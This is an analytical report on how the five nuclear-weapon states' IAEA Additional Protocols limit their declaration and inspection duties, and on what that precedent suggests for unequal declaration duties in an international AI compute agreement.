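# The Additional Protocols of the nuclear-weapon states and unequal declaration duties in an AI agreement

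## What do nuclear safeguards ask of states with and without nuclear weapons?

An Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. It supplements an older inspection agreement by requiring the state to tell the IAEA about more of its nuclear activity and allowing inspectors to visit more places. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a standard text in 1997. States without nuclear weapons that conclude a protocol accept all of it, but the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom each chose which parts to accept in their own protocols. The five strongest parties therefore have lighter duties than the rest, which is a precedent for considering whether an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could set different duties for the states that lead in it.

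### Two classes of state

The distinction between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017), a report to the US Congress, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition. A country that tested its first device later can join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

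Non-nuclear-weapon states give up nuclear weapons, and Article III of the treaty obliges them to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It covers all nuclear material in all their peaceful nuclear activities, on their territory or under their control anywhere. Most of the work is bookkeeping. The government gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities, with design information for each facility. Under the model agreement, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, the books cover "material balance areas", zones in which it is possible to measure every quantity that enters or leaves. The test for each area is a subtraction:

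material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

The book inventory is the last measured stock, adjusted for every recorded change since. The physical inventory is the stock found by a new measurement on site. Some difference between the two is normal because measurements are imprecise. A difference too large to be measurement error suggests that someone may have removed material.

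The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation. They have voluntary offer agreements instead. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* page, a state with such an agreement notifies the IAEA of some or all of its civilian facilities, and the IAEA selects the ones where it will apply safeguards. A third kind of agreement, covering only specified items and facilities, applies in three states outside the treaty. Voluntary safeguards can be light in practice. The United States may exclude any facility of direct national security significance, and in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, Hirsch (2004) counted 18 inspections there since 1980, although more than 250 facilities had been made eligible. Every inspection since 1993 had taken place at the United States' request, to confirm that material it had declared surplus to defence needs was not returning to weapons use. In a non-nuclear-weapon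 state, the IAEA must apply safeguards at every eligible facility.

### Iraq and the Model Additional Protocol

A comprehensive agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has declared it. But Kerr and Nikitin point out that the IAEA could in practice inspect only what a government had declared. Iraq, a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, built an undeclared weapons programme that the IAEA could not inspect.

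After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had set up a network of undeclared nuclear facilities around the country, some of them at the Tuwaitha research centre, very close to a reactor that the IAEA was inspecting. Iraqi scientists had tried three methods of enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs) and had separated small amounts of plutonium. Hirsch recounts that estimates before the war had put Iraq at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb. David Kay of the IAEA told the US Senate afterwards that Iraq had been 12 to 18 months away. The agency had the legal power to demand "special inspections" of suspect places but had hardly ever used it.

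The IAEA had similar trouble with North Korea in the same years. At the end of 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol* page, the agency could take some of the measures, such as environmental sampling and the use of satellite images, under existing agreements. Others needed new legal authority, above all the requirement that states provide information about, and access to, every part of the nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste storage. The Model Additional Protocol of May 1997 provided that authority.

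A comprehensive agreement does not oblige a state to conclude an Additional Protocol, but a state with such an agreement that concludes one must accept every provision. After hard negotiation in 1996 and 1997, the Board settled on a different rule for the five nuclear-weapon states. In the foreword to the model text, it asked for protocols with the measures that each of them "has identified as capable of contributing" to the protocol's aims, so each state chooses which duties it will take on.

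### What a state declares

Article 2 of the model text contains the list. In plain words, a state that accepts all of it declares:

- **2.a(i)** fuel-cycle research without nuclear material that the government funds, authorises or controls, and where it takes place;
- **2.a(ii)** operating details of nuclear facilities that the IAEA asks for and the state agrees to give;
- **2.a(iii)** every building on each nuclear site, with its use, its contents and a map;
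- **2.a(iv)** the scale of work at each place that carries out listed activities, such as making parts for enrichment centrifuges;
- **2.a(v)** uranium mines and uranium and thorium concentration plants, with their capacity and the country's total output;
- **2.a(vi)** large stocks of raw uranium and thorium, and large exports and imports of them for non-nuclear use;
- **2.a(vii)** nuclear material that the IAEA has exempted from ordinary safeguards;
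- **2.a(viii)** the location and further processing of certain wastes that contain plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, once safeguards on them have ended;
- **2.a(ix)** exports of listed nuclear equipment and materials and, if the IAEA asks, confirmation of imports;
- **2.a(x)** the approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years;
- **2.b(i)** private research on enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of such wastes, outside government funding and control;
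- **2.b(ii)** activities at places near or far that the IAEA suspects of a working connection with a nuclear site.

The two entries under 2.b are weaker duties because they require the state only to make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information. For most categories, the state must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and update it by 15 May each year. It must report exports every quarter.

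Much of the list covers places that hold no nuclear material, and this is the protocol's biggest departure from the older bookkeeping. A workshop that makes centrifuge parts has no uranium to weigh, yet no one can build a secret enrichment plant without such parts. Hirsch gives the example of the Kalaye Electric workshop, which Iran acknowledged in 2003 as a producer of centrifuge components and which would belong under 2.a(iv). Because private manufacturers have to open part of their business to an international body, the entries for such places are very general, often giving only a location and the scale of operations.

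### From declaration to visit

The IAEA must not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It compares each one with the other information it has, such as the state's earlier reports, satellite images, samples and other governments' declarations. Suppose a state reports exporting enrichment equipment and names where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm the purchase, and that state has sixty days to answer. If the importing state's own declaration contains no place where such equipment would belong, the IAEA must give its government a chance to explain the inconsistency before drawing any conclusion.

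Complementary access gives inspectors the right to visit nuclear sites, and the mines, stores and waste locations in categories (v) to (viii), on a selective basis to assure themselves that there is nothing undeclared. Hirsch calls that right absolute. To visit a research laboratory or component factory outside a nuclear site, inspectors must first have a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete, or have found an inconsistency in it. A state that is "unable" to let them into such a place must try to satisfy the IAEA in some other way. On Hirsch's reading, the drafters meant a state to count as "unable" only if access would conflict with its fundamental law.

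The IAEA may also seek access to a location that appears in no declaration, in order to resolve a question. Inspectors first take environmental samples, such as surface swipes, air or soil, which a laboratory checks for traces of nuclear work. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples leave the question open. Access normally requires 24 hours' notice. The minimum is two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting. This shorter notice period grew out of the experience at Tuwaitha.

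Two further provisions adjust how much inspectors can see. During a visit, managed access lets a state hide commercial information or details that would help someone build a weapon, for example by shrouding equipment or switching off computer screens. The arrangements must still allow the IAEA to obtain credible assurance that the place holds nothing undeclared. In wide-area environmental sampling, inspectors collect samples across a region to look for an activity whose location is unknown. The IAEA may ask for this only after the Board has approved the method and its procedures. In 2004 Hirsch judged that the technique was not yet fully developed, and he expected many states to resist it because it is so indiscriminate.

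### What an AI declaration could contain

An AI agreement would need its own version of Article 2. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), sets out what the parties would have to check. It considers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, so that smaller users stay outside the rules. Among these large uses, the parties would want to know whether a state's declared uses comply with the agreement and whether there are undeclared ones, in either known or hidden data centers. A declaration that serves those checks would plausibly cover chips, data centers and large training runs.

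The chip inventory would list the numbers, types, owners and locations of chips, and any transfers abroad. It needs a common unit because chips differ greatly in computing power. Nuclear accounting handles the same problem with the "effective kilogram". For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms at 20 percent count as 4 effective kilograms and 100 kilograms at 90 percent count as 81. Analysts of AI compute use the "H100-equivalent", which is a chip's peak number of operations per second in a low-precision number format, divided by that of Nvidia's H100 chip. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses this unit but warns that it ignores memory and software, which also affect a chip's usefulness.

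Data centers are the closest equivalent to nuclear sites. A state could declare each one's location, operator, power supply and installed chips, and report planned construction much as 2.a(x) requires fuel-cycle plans. Training runs are the most sensitive part. A state might declare when and where a company trained a model, how much computation the training used, and perhaps the results of safety tests. Further checks require some way to identify the model, data and code involved, which companies and governments have good reason to keep secret. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that states make such declarations through technology that preserves confidentiality. Their scheme also covers mass deployment, so states might have to declare the large-scale running of finished models too.

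One of their verification methods closely resembles the nuclear subtraction. Sensors such as power meters would estimate the total computing work a data center has done, and the declared jobs would have to add up to that total. Any remainder would be computation unaccounted for. They acknowledge that the method still has unsolved technical problems. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

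Simply comparing records already reveals discrepancies. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. An inspectorate would ask both governments to explain a gap like this, though it does not prove smuggling, because trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons.

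### Which states lead

The phrase "leading AI powers" usually means the United States and China, but even those two have unequal shares of AI compute (the specialised chips and the data centers that house them). According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, about 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18 percent or so. The American lead is growing, and a Taiwanese news report on the same research, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts the US share of compute newly acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent. The report also says that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but a lower share of computing power because it relies on weaker chips.

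China's figure is less certain. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that the country had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but was confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would make China's share about a sixth. Some of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025.

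A state's share of compute also depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. ChinaTalk's total includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, whereas Epoch AI's shares count chips in the country where they end up. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented chips made up roughly a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, and a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models. A US rule issued that month restricts such rentals, so the proportion may fall. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including machines in other countries. If a Chinese laboratory runs jobs on an American company's chip in a Malaysian data center, the chip could count towards any of the three countries, and the drafters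 of an agreement would have to decide which of them declares it.

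## Why did the nuclear-weapon states accept Additional Protocols at all?

All five nuclear-weapon states signed an Additional Protocol, although the NPT does not oblige them to accept any safeguards. The protocol is meant to uncover secret weapons programmes, and there is little point in looking for one in a country that openly has nuclear weapons. They signed largely because other countries had made it a question of fairness, in an argument about commerce that began thirty years earlier.

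### The commercial complaint of the 1960s

During the NPT negotiations in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon members of the European Community opposed the provision that required safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. According to the US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, they feared that inspections might stop plants from running efficiently and that inspectors with access to buildings and records might give away trade secrets. Competitors in the United States would have neither problem. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a page from DTIRP, the Defense Department programme that prepares American sites for treaty inspections, says non-nuclear-weapon states also objected to the cost, since they expected to pay for expensive verification while the nuclear-weapon states paid nothing.

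Negotiators tried and failed to write safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states into the NPT. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to getting the major industrial countries to accept the treaty. On 2 December President Johnson said that his own country was willing to live under the safeguards it wanted others to adopt. He offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance", once safeguards under the treaty were in force elsewhere. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

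West Germany and Japan both publicly emphasised the importance of these offers. The US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, in *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), later called Johnson's offer "critical" to the two countries' acceptance of the treaty. Americans wrote all three accounts and naturally credited an American concession, but the timing and the German and Japanese statements make the claim believable.

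In 1977 the United States and the IAEA signed an agreement based on the offer. According to its preamble, the agreement was meant to encourage states to join the NPT by demonstrating that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The two parties added that its purpose therefore differed from that of an ordinary agreement. Inspections in the United States were meant to put American companies to the same trouble as their Japanese competitors, rather than to verify, as in Japan, that nobody had diverted material to a bomb, so the IAEA had to use the same procedures in both countries. But the United States could still remove a facility from the list if the facility became associated with national security, or move nuclear material to a place that inspectors could not visit.

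In 1970 and 1971, a committee of nearly 50 governments worked out the details of the new safeguards system. Its members realised that the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together, so treating everyone equally would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed that the agency carry out full inspections only at American and British facilities that were of advanced design or sensitive for international competition, and lighter checks at the rest. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed this. The countries that had complained were satisfied with full inspections in the places where their companies had most to lose.

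For a while the IAEA did roughly that. In 1981 it chose two American power reactors and a fuel fabrication plant, and until 1988 it switched to others about every two years. Between 1983 and 1985 its inspectors also made unannounced visits to a centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. DTIRP reports that from 1990 to 1993 the agency selected no American facilities because it was short of money. When inspections resumed in 1994, they covered surplus weapons material, which has no bearing on commercial competition. When governments began negotiating the Additional Protocol, American companies had therefore been free of the promised burden for several years. In the two decades or so after 1980, the IAEA carried out more than 40,000 inspections in non-nuclear-weapon states.

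### Egypt, Spain and Belgium ask for wider duties

In June 1996 the IAEA's Board set up a committee, known as Committee 24, to settle the text of the new protocol. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), a Brookhaven National Laboratory study, reconstructs the debates from official records. The IAEA's secretariat had already written three drafts, whose titles referred only to comprehensive safeguards agreements. That wording left out the nuclear-weapon states, as well as India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT.

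At the first meetings, in July 1996, Egypt proposed a paragraph calling for the whole safeguards system, including the new measures, to apply "in a universal and non-discriminatory manner". Many states with comprehensive agreements sympathised. But Rosenthal and colleagues note that speakers who called for universality often did not make clear what they meant. Some may have wanted every state to accept the entire protocol eventually, and others may have wanted every state to accept only the parts relevant to it.

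Spain argued for the second of these. Clandestine material could by definition exist only in a country that had promised to declare everything, so the countries with comprehensive agreements would remain the main focus. But the IAEA would need help from other countries to detect such material. A state that sells equipment, for example, knows things about the buyer's programme that the buyer may be hiding. Spain concluded that states without comprehensive agreements were obliged to carry out whatever measures applied to them. It first suggested separate model protocols for these states, which the committee would examine and the Board would approve. In October it proposed a single text, with footnotes marking each article that did not apply to nuclear-weapon states.

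Belgium proposed a looser arrangement, a foreword under which the nuclear-weapon states would "identify the measures they can apply" without undermining their obligation under Article I of the NPT not to help other states obtain nuclear weapons. Other states without comprehensive agreements would choose measures according to their own safeguards policies. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and several others supported the proposal at least in part.

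Brazil objected to letting states choose their own duties. This is a serious objection, because a government that can do so has every reason to choose the easy ones. Spain's footnotes would have addressed it better than Belgium's foreword, because all the parties would have negotiated one set of exemptions for the five nuclear-weapon states. China and India also opposed Belgium's text. India wanted the text to make clear that the protocol could apply only to states with comprehensive agreements.

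Russia argued that including the nuclear-weapon states was unrealistic because they had so many nuclear facilities and monitoring and inspecting them would cost so much. Calculations from 1970 support the point about cost, but that was not a reason to exclude these states. Australia's compromise had already shown that the IAEA could inspect a few facilities and leave the others alone. Visits under the new protocol would also be selective, and reading a declaration costs far less than sending inspectors.

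In October the nuclear-weapon states still agreed with India that the title should refer to comprehensive agreements. By January 1997 most of them had decided to accept some of the measures, and Russia and Britain supported a title without that restriction.

### A "certain degree of parallelism"

Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries, and what they would accept was linked to what the five nuclear-weapon states would accept. Rosenthal and colleagues think Belgium's proposal already took account of this link. The chairman made it explicit when he opened the January session. He told the committee that the five had been consulting each other since October about which of the measures they would adopt, and about how to ensure that the commitments of states with and without nuclear weapons would proceed "with a certain degree of parallelism".

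Under the chairman's plan, the five nuclear-weapon states would set out their positions at the Board meeting that was to approve the protocol, so that the other governments would know those positions before they decided. He postponed discussion of the title, preamble and foreword, which determined whom the protocol was for, to leave time for further informal talks.

Britain then presented a text that the five had agreed on. Under it, the IAEA's Director General would be asked to negotiate agreements containing the measures that each nuclear-weapon state had identified as able to contribute to the protocol's non-proliferation aims and consistent with Article I. Britain said the five would accept nothing more, and the United States warned that attempts to improve the text would fail. France explained that the resulting agreements would not be uniform. The five already had different voluntary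 offer agreements, because some kept their civilian and military programmes apart while in others the two overlapped.

Most of the non-nuclear-weapon states could accept the British text, but some disliked that it let the five nuclear-weapon states choose their own measures. Australia proposed two changes. Each nuclear-weapon state would identify its measures "in consultation with the Agency", and the measures would have to serve the protocol's efficiency aims as well as its non-proliferation aims. The word "efficiency" mattered to countries worried about the cost of safeguards, because it covered practical matters such as issuing visas to inspectors.

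The chairman put both changes into his next draft, with "after consultations" in place of "in consultation". China and Russia asked him to delete the consultation clause, while France and Australia asked him to keep it. The clause stayed in the February draft. China then objected to both changes. The United States, Britain, France and Japan replied that they could give up the consultation clause but not the change on efficiency, and this became the basis of the settlement. Australia still wanted to keep the clause, explaining that it expressed a hope that the five would take the IAEA's technical views into account as far as possible. The chairman dropped it from his text of 2 April. Mexico urged him to put it back. Japan was disappointed, but thought the IAEA could always start such consultations itself. The chairman said that the phrase was useful but not essential.

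A government required to consult could still have ignored the advice. But the IAEA would have told it which measures would help most, and if it rejected them, the other members could have asked why. Without the clause, a nuclear-weapon state did not have to discuss its choice of measures with anyone until it negotiated the protocol.

### Two tests, and who applies them

Under the final foreword, a measure in a nuclear-weapon state's protocol must be able to serve the protocol's "non-proliferation and efficiency aims" when applied in that state, and it must not conflict with the state's obligations under Article I of the NPT.

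The meaning of the first test depends on the protocol's main aim, which is to detect undeclared activity in non-nuclear-weapon states. A declaration from France or Britain is therefore useful when it helps the IAEA learn about a non-nuclear-weapon state. A British report of an equipment export does this, but a map of a British weapons laboratory would not. The minister Kim Howells gave Parliament this reasoning in April 2000 (Hansard, 2000). He said Britain would declare work done for or with non-nuclear-weapon states, and the IAEA would combine this with other information to build a comprehensive picture of nuclear activity in those states.

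Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits how much access a nuclear-weapon state can give inspectors. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons. If a nuclear-weapon state gave them detailed access to the places where it makes weapons, it could pass on knowledge that the treaty forbids it to share. Access that did so would be unlawful, even if it improved safeguards.

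The foreword does not mention commercial disadvantage. Suppose a measure would burden a French company exactly as much as a German one but would reveal nothing about any non-nuclear-weapon state. Under the American agreement of 1977, the equal burden would have been a good reason to apply the measure. On a plain reading of the 1997 foreword, the measure fails the first test unless it makes safeguards more efficient. Equal treatment arguably also serves non-proliferation by persuading other states to accept the protocol, but the text does not require a state to read it that broadly.

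Each nuclear-weapon state decides for itself which measures meet the tests. The Director General negotiates the protocol and the Board must approve it, so in principle the Board could reject one that contained too little. But under the foreword, the protocol is to contain the measures that the state itself "has identified", and a government need not give a reason for leaving something out. The Acronym Institute recorded that the IAEA's General Conference, which includes all member states, later supported the same formula.

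The five nuclear-weapon states had a political commitment to act in parallel, but no one had defined how much parallelism would satisfy it. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the five had no obligation to accept a protocol and no deadline, but did accept an obligation to act with a certain degree of parallelism. Calling this an obligation seems too strong. The phrase comes from the chairman's account of what the five had been discussing, which he twice described as his own understanding. The committee repeated it in its report and recommended that the Board take account of it, but it does not appear in the Model Protocol.

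States outside the NPT had still more freedom. Under the foreword, the Director General is to negotiate with those "that are prepared to accept" some of the measures. Egypt, Syria and Jordan wanted to remove these words because they made participation voluntary. India, Pakistan and Cuba opposed the whole provision, and objected to it in roughly three quarters of what they said in the committee.

### The five statements of 15 May 1997

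At the Board's special session on 15 May, each of the five nuclear-weapon states said which provisions it was prepared to accept. Board members largely expected this, because Director General Hans Blix had told a conference in The Hague a week earlier that all five intended to apply measures of their own choosing. *New IAEA Safeguards Protocol* (1997), in the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, reprints his speech.

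The United States made the broadest offer. Its delegation read out a letter from President Clinton, who intended to accept the whole protocol, make it legally binding, and apply all its provisions except where they involved information or locations of direct national security significance. The exception was almost word for word the one Johnson had made thirty years before. The Americans had already announced their position during the negotiation to encourage non-nuclear-weapon states to accept the text, according to the conference paper *The Model Protocol Strengthening IAEA*.

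France and Britain submitted detailed position papers in which they said they would apply the measures where non-nuclear-weapon states were involved in the activity concerned (the partner condition). Within that limit, their protocols would be legally binding, allow complementary access, and include the measures for efficiency. The British government later placed its statement and list of measures in the House of Lords library, as a minister told the House in November 1997 (Hansard, 1997).

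Russia and China also tied their offers to activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states, but they did not offer complementary access. The IAEA would receive their declarations but have no right under the protocols to visit the places concerned.

In the 1997 news report *IAEA Approves '93+2' Protocol; Awaits Adoption by Member-States*, Diamond wrote that Britain and France would accept almost all of the new measures and that Russia and China would probably accept fewer, for national security reasons. He also wrote that the five wanted to make the protocol more acceptable and to show that they were not seeking a commercial advantage. The American offer fits the second aim well because it covered purely domestic civilian work, but the other four offers fit it less well. "Almost all" can only refer to the number of measures, since the partner condition narrows what each of them covers. A French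 company working only for French customers would have little to declare, while a German company doing the same work would have to declare it.

### Did consensus depend on the offers?

Rosenthal and colleagues consider it "safe to say" that the Board could not have reached consensus on the Model Protocol without these commitments. The best evidence is that the chairman arranged for the Board to hear from the five nuclear-weapon states before it decided, and the committee recorded this arrangement in its report. At the last meetings, on 3 April, Japan said it attached great importance to parallelism and to the Board's deciding in the light of the five states' positions. Germany supported Japan.

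Senator Michel Pelchat reviewed the negotiation for the French parliament five years later, and his report supports the same conclusion. Pelchat (2002), *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, names Japan, Germany, Canada, Spain and Belgium as countries with large civilian industries that wanted to avoid a heavier inspection burden and further discrimination in comparison with the five nuclear powers and with India, Pakistan and Israel. Some of these countries had made the same complaint in 1967.

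This evidence calls for caution, partly because the US Department of Energy paid for the Brookhaven study, although *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), on the blog Arms Control Law, credits the study with taking care to report the views of many different governments. A bigger problem, which Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge, is that the official records are only summaries and leave out the private talks where delegates often settled the hardest questions. In the statements they report, no government threatens to block the protocol unless the five nuclear-weapon states make offers.

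The non-nuclear-weapon states also obtained other concessions. According to Pelchat, complementary access would not be systematic, and the IAEA agreed to relax its traditional inspections once it was satisfied that a country had no undeclared activities. A German or Japanese company may have valued lighter inspections at home more than heavier ones in France. By 6 April, Peterson (1997) expected the Board to approve the text without much further debate (*Strengthened IAEA Safeguards System Approved*, a note from the US mission to the IAEA). The five nuclear-weapon states made their formal statements nearly six weeks later, but they had already made clear that they would contribute something.

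On this evidence, the industrial states would very likely have refused to approve the protocol if the five had offered nothing. The records do not show whether the industrial states needed these particular offers. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations went further and wrote that a strong Model Protocol had been "critically dependent" on acceptance by the United States. But the committee was recommending ratification and had an interest in making the American contribution look decisive.

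The offers did much less to equalise costs. In the debate of April 2000, Howells estimated that the protocol would cost the affected British businesses about £150,000 in the first year. Existing safeguards were costing British Nuclear Fuels alone more than £10 million a year. The non-nuclear-weapon states accepted this, just as they had accepted a small sample of inspections in 1971. They also approved the Model Protocol after hearing Russia and China offer declarations without access for inspectors. In 1997, then, they required each of the five nuclear-weapon states to take on some of the new duties, but not an equal share.

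## What does each of the five protocols keep and leave out?

The offers of May 1997 led to five separate agreements with the IAEA. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998, Britain and France in September, China in December, and Russia in March 2000. China's protocol was the first to come into force, in March 2002, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Britain's and France's followed in April 2004 and Russia's in October 2007. The protocol of the United States, which had made the broadest offer, came into force last, in January 2009.

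Later that year Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009), at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, compared the texts article by article in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*. Their paper is the natural starting point, but it contains some mistakes. It gives two dates for the Russian protocol's entry into force, 16 February 2000 and 16 October 2007. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* confirm the 2007 date, and Russia did not sign until 22 March 2000. The paper also calls the American national security exclusion unique, although it quotes a very similar Russian clause. It describes the British protocol more loosely than the wording allows, which casts some doubt on its similar descriptions of the French, Russian and Chinese protocols.

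The five governments limited the Model Additional Protocol in different ways. The United States kept the whole text but reserved a right to make exceptions. Britain, France, Russia and China attached the partner condition to most of what they declare, so they must declare those activities only if a non-nuclear-weapon state is involved. These four also removed some provisions, and Russia and China removed everything on complementary access.

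### Exceptions for national security

The American protocol copies the model almost word for word, with additions to Article 1. Under the new paragraph 1.b, the United States applies every provision except where doing so would result in "access by the Agency to activities with direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them.

The United States has "sole discretion" over whether an activity qualifies for the exclusion and how to invoke it, according to the State Department's analysis of the protocol, sent to the Senate in 2002. In practice, the department or agency that the activity concerns makes the decision, under principles agreed in advance and subject to the President's authority. Uribe and colleagues add that the United States does not have to justify the decision to the IAEA or to other governments.

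The exclusion covers declarations as well as visits, so the United States can leave a building out of its declaration and avoid having to refuse inspectors access to it. The State Department told the Senate that the United States would have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some at locations in its civil nuclear programme, and that the IAEA knew and accepted this. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, undeclared nuclear material would be grounds for suspecting a breach of the safeguards agreement.

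Paragraph 1.c gives the United States the milder option of using managed access to protect activities of direct national security significance. Non-nuclear-weapon states have no right to use managed access for this purpose. A laboratory that does civilian and defence work in the same building could cover the defence equipment and still let inspectors in.

How much the exclusion removes depends on how American officials use it. According to Uribe and colleagues, these officials are to protect everything under the Department of Defense's jurisdiction, either by excluding it or through managed access. This includes military installations, defence-funded research and some factories that contractors own and run. Uribe and colleagues warn that the United States could in theory go much further and apply the protocol only at a few isolated, convenient places, or block complementary access entirely.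 The words "only" and "direct" in the clause count against such a wide reading, but no outside body can review the decision, so in practice American officials choose how far to respect those words.

Russia's Article 1 has the same structure, with an exception for cases where applying the protocol "would jeopardize the security or the national interest of the Russian Federation". On its face this is broader than the American clause, because a national interest can be commercial and the threat to it need not be direct. The clause does not name anyone to judge whether the condition is met, so the Russian government presumably decides. However, Russia has less to exclude, since its protocol gives inspectors no right to visit anything. The clause only allows it to withhold information, such as the details of an export.

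Britain and France have no such clause, according to *Additional Protocol*, a 2024 overview by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in the United States. Uribe and colleagues do not report one for China either. All three countries rely instead on duties that were narrower from the start.

### Declaring only what involves another state

The partner condition sounds like a single rule, but the British drafters wrote a slightly different version into each entry. In the current text, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), Britain declares:

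- government research that is for a non-nuclear-weapon state, in cooperation with one, "or otherwise relevant to" one, and private research on sensitive subjects that is in cooperation with one or otherwise relevant to it;
- listed manufacturing that involves "links with fuel cycle operations" in such a state;
- mines and concentration plants that produce for such a state, with their output for it;
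- exempted nuclear material that someone in Britain processes or uses for such a state;
- certain wastes that come from such a state or are going to one.

The words "relevant" and "links" cover more than joint projects. Suppose a British laboratory, working alone, develops a way to reprocess a type of fuel that only one non-nuclear-weapon state uses. The research is arguably relevant to that state. Article 2 does not explain how close the connection has to be. Britain makes the first judgement when it writes its declaration. The IAEA can ask Britain to clarify or expand on what it has declared, but it has nothing to ask about if Britain has left the activity out.

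Two British duties apply whether or not a non-nuclear-weapon state is involved. Britain must submit its approved plans for the civil fuel cycle over the next ten years, and it must provide agreed operating details about facilities designated under its safeguards agreement. Uribe and colleagues overlook both duties when they write that Britain limits Article 2 to activities for or with non-nuclear-weapon states. They use much the same words about France, Russia and China, so those countries' protocols may contain similar exceptions.

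Article 2.a.(vi) of the Model Additional Protocol requires a state to report large stocks of raw uranium and thorium. Britain has to report only its trade in these materials with non-nuclear-weapon states, once it passes 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium in a year. If a British company imports 50 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Australia, that year's declaration must include the material's quantity, location and intended use. If the material then stays in a warehouse for ten years, later declarations need not mention it.

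Britain leaves out two of the model's entries entirely: 2.a(iii), the description of every building on a nuclear site, and 2.b(ii), activities that the IAEA suspects are functionally related to a site. France leaves out both of these and also 2.a(vii), on exempted nuclear material.

Russia omits these three and the ten-year plans. In a July 1998 statement to the IAEA, quoted by Uribe and colleagues, the Russian government said it meant to cover nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, Russian nuclear material in other countries, and fuel-cycle cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states "which has nuclear non-proliferation significance". If Russia applies its protocol this way, a project with a foreign partner can go undeclared because Russian officials decide it has no such significance.

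China's protocol mainly cuts reporting on research. According to Uribe and colleagues, China omits the entries on government research, operating details and site buildings. It keeps the entry on research outside government control, but limits it to work involving a non-nuclear-weapon state and supplies the information only when the IAEA asks. This is a strange selection because China's nuclear industry belongs largely to the state, and most of the research that could matter to the IAEA is government research.

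### What inspectors may do

The Russian and Chinese protocols omit Articles 4 to 9 of the Model Additional Protocol. Those articles cover the right to visit, what inspectors may do when they arrive, managed access, and environmental sampling at particular places and across a region. The IAEA can still read the two states' declarations and compare them with other information. It can presumably also ask for clarification, since Uribe and colleagues do not list that provision among the omissions. China also omits Article 10, under which the IAEA reports to a state on its activities there and its conclusions.

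Russia's older safeguards agreement does not cover what its protocol leaves out. Under the Soviet agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985), inspectors check nuclear material in peaceful facilities that the government has listed. The government may remove a facility from the list "as it deems appropriate". The agreement does not cover workshops that hold no nuclear material. In 2009, according to Uribe and colleagues, the IAEA was not safeguarding any facility in Russia.

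Britain's protocol keeps Articles 4 to 9 but changes the permitted reasons for a visit. It omits the model protocol's general right to check nuclear sites and mines for undeclared material. The IAEA may visit most declared places only if it has a question about the declaration or finds an inconsistency in it, or if the visit would make safeguards at designated facilities more effective or efficient. Inspectors may also confirm that a designated facility has been decommissioned. Britain's rules differ because it lawfully has nuclear material and activities that it does not declare, so a search for undeclared ones would make little sense.

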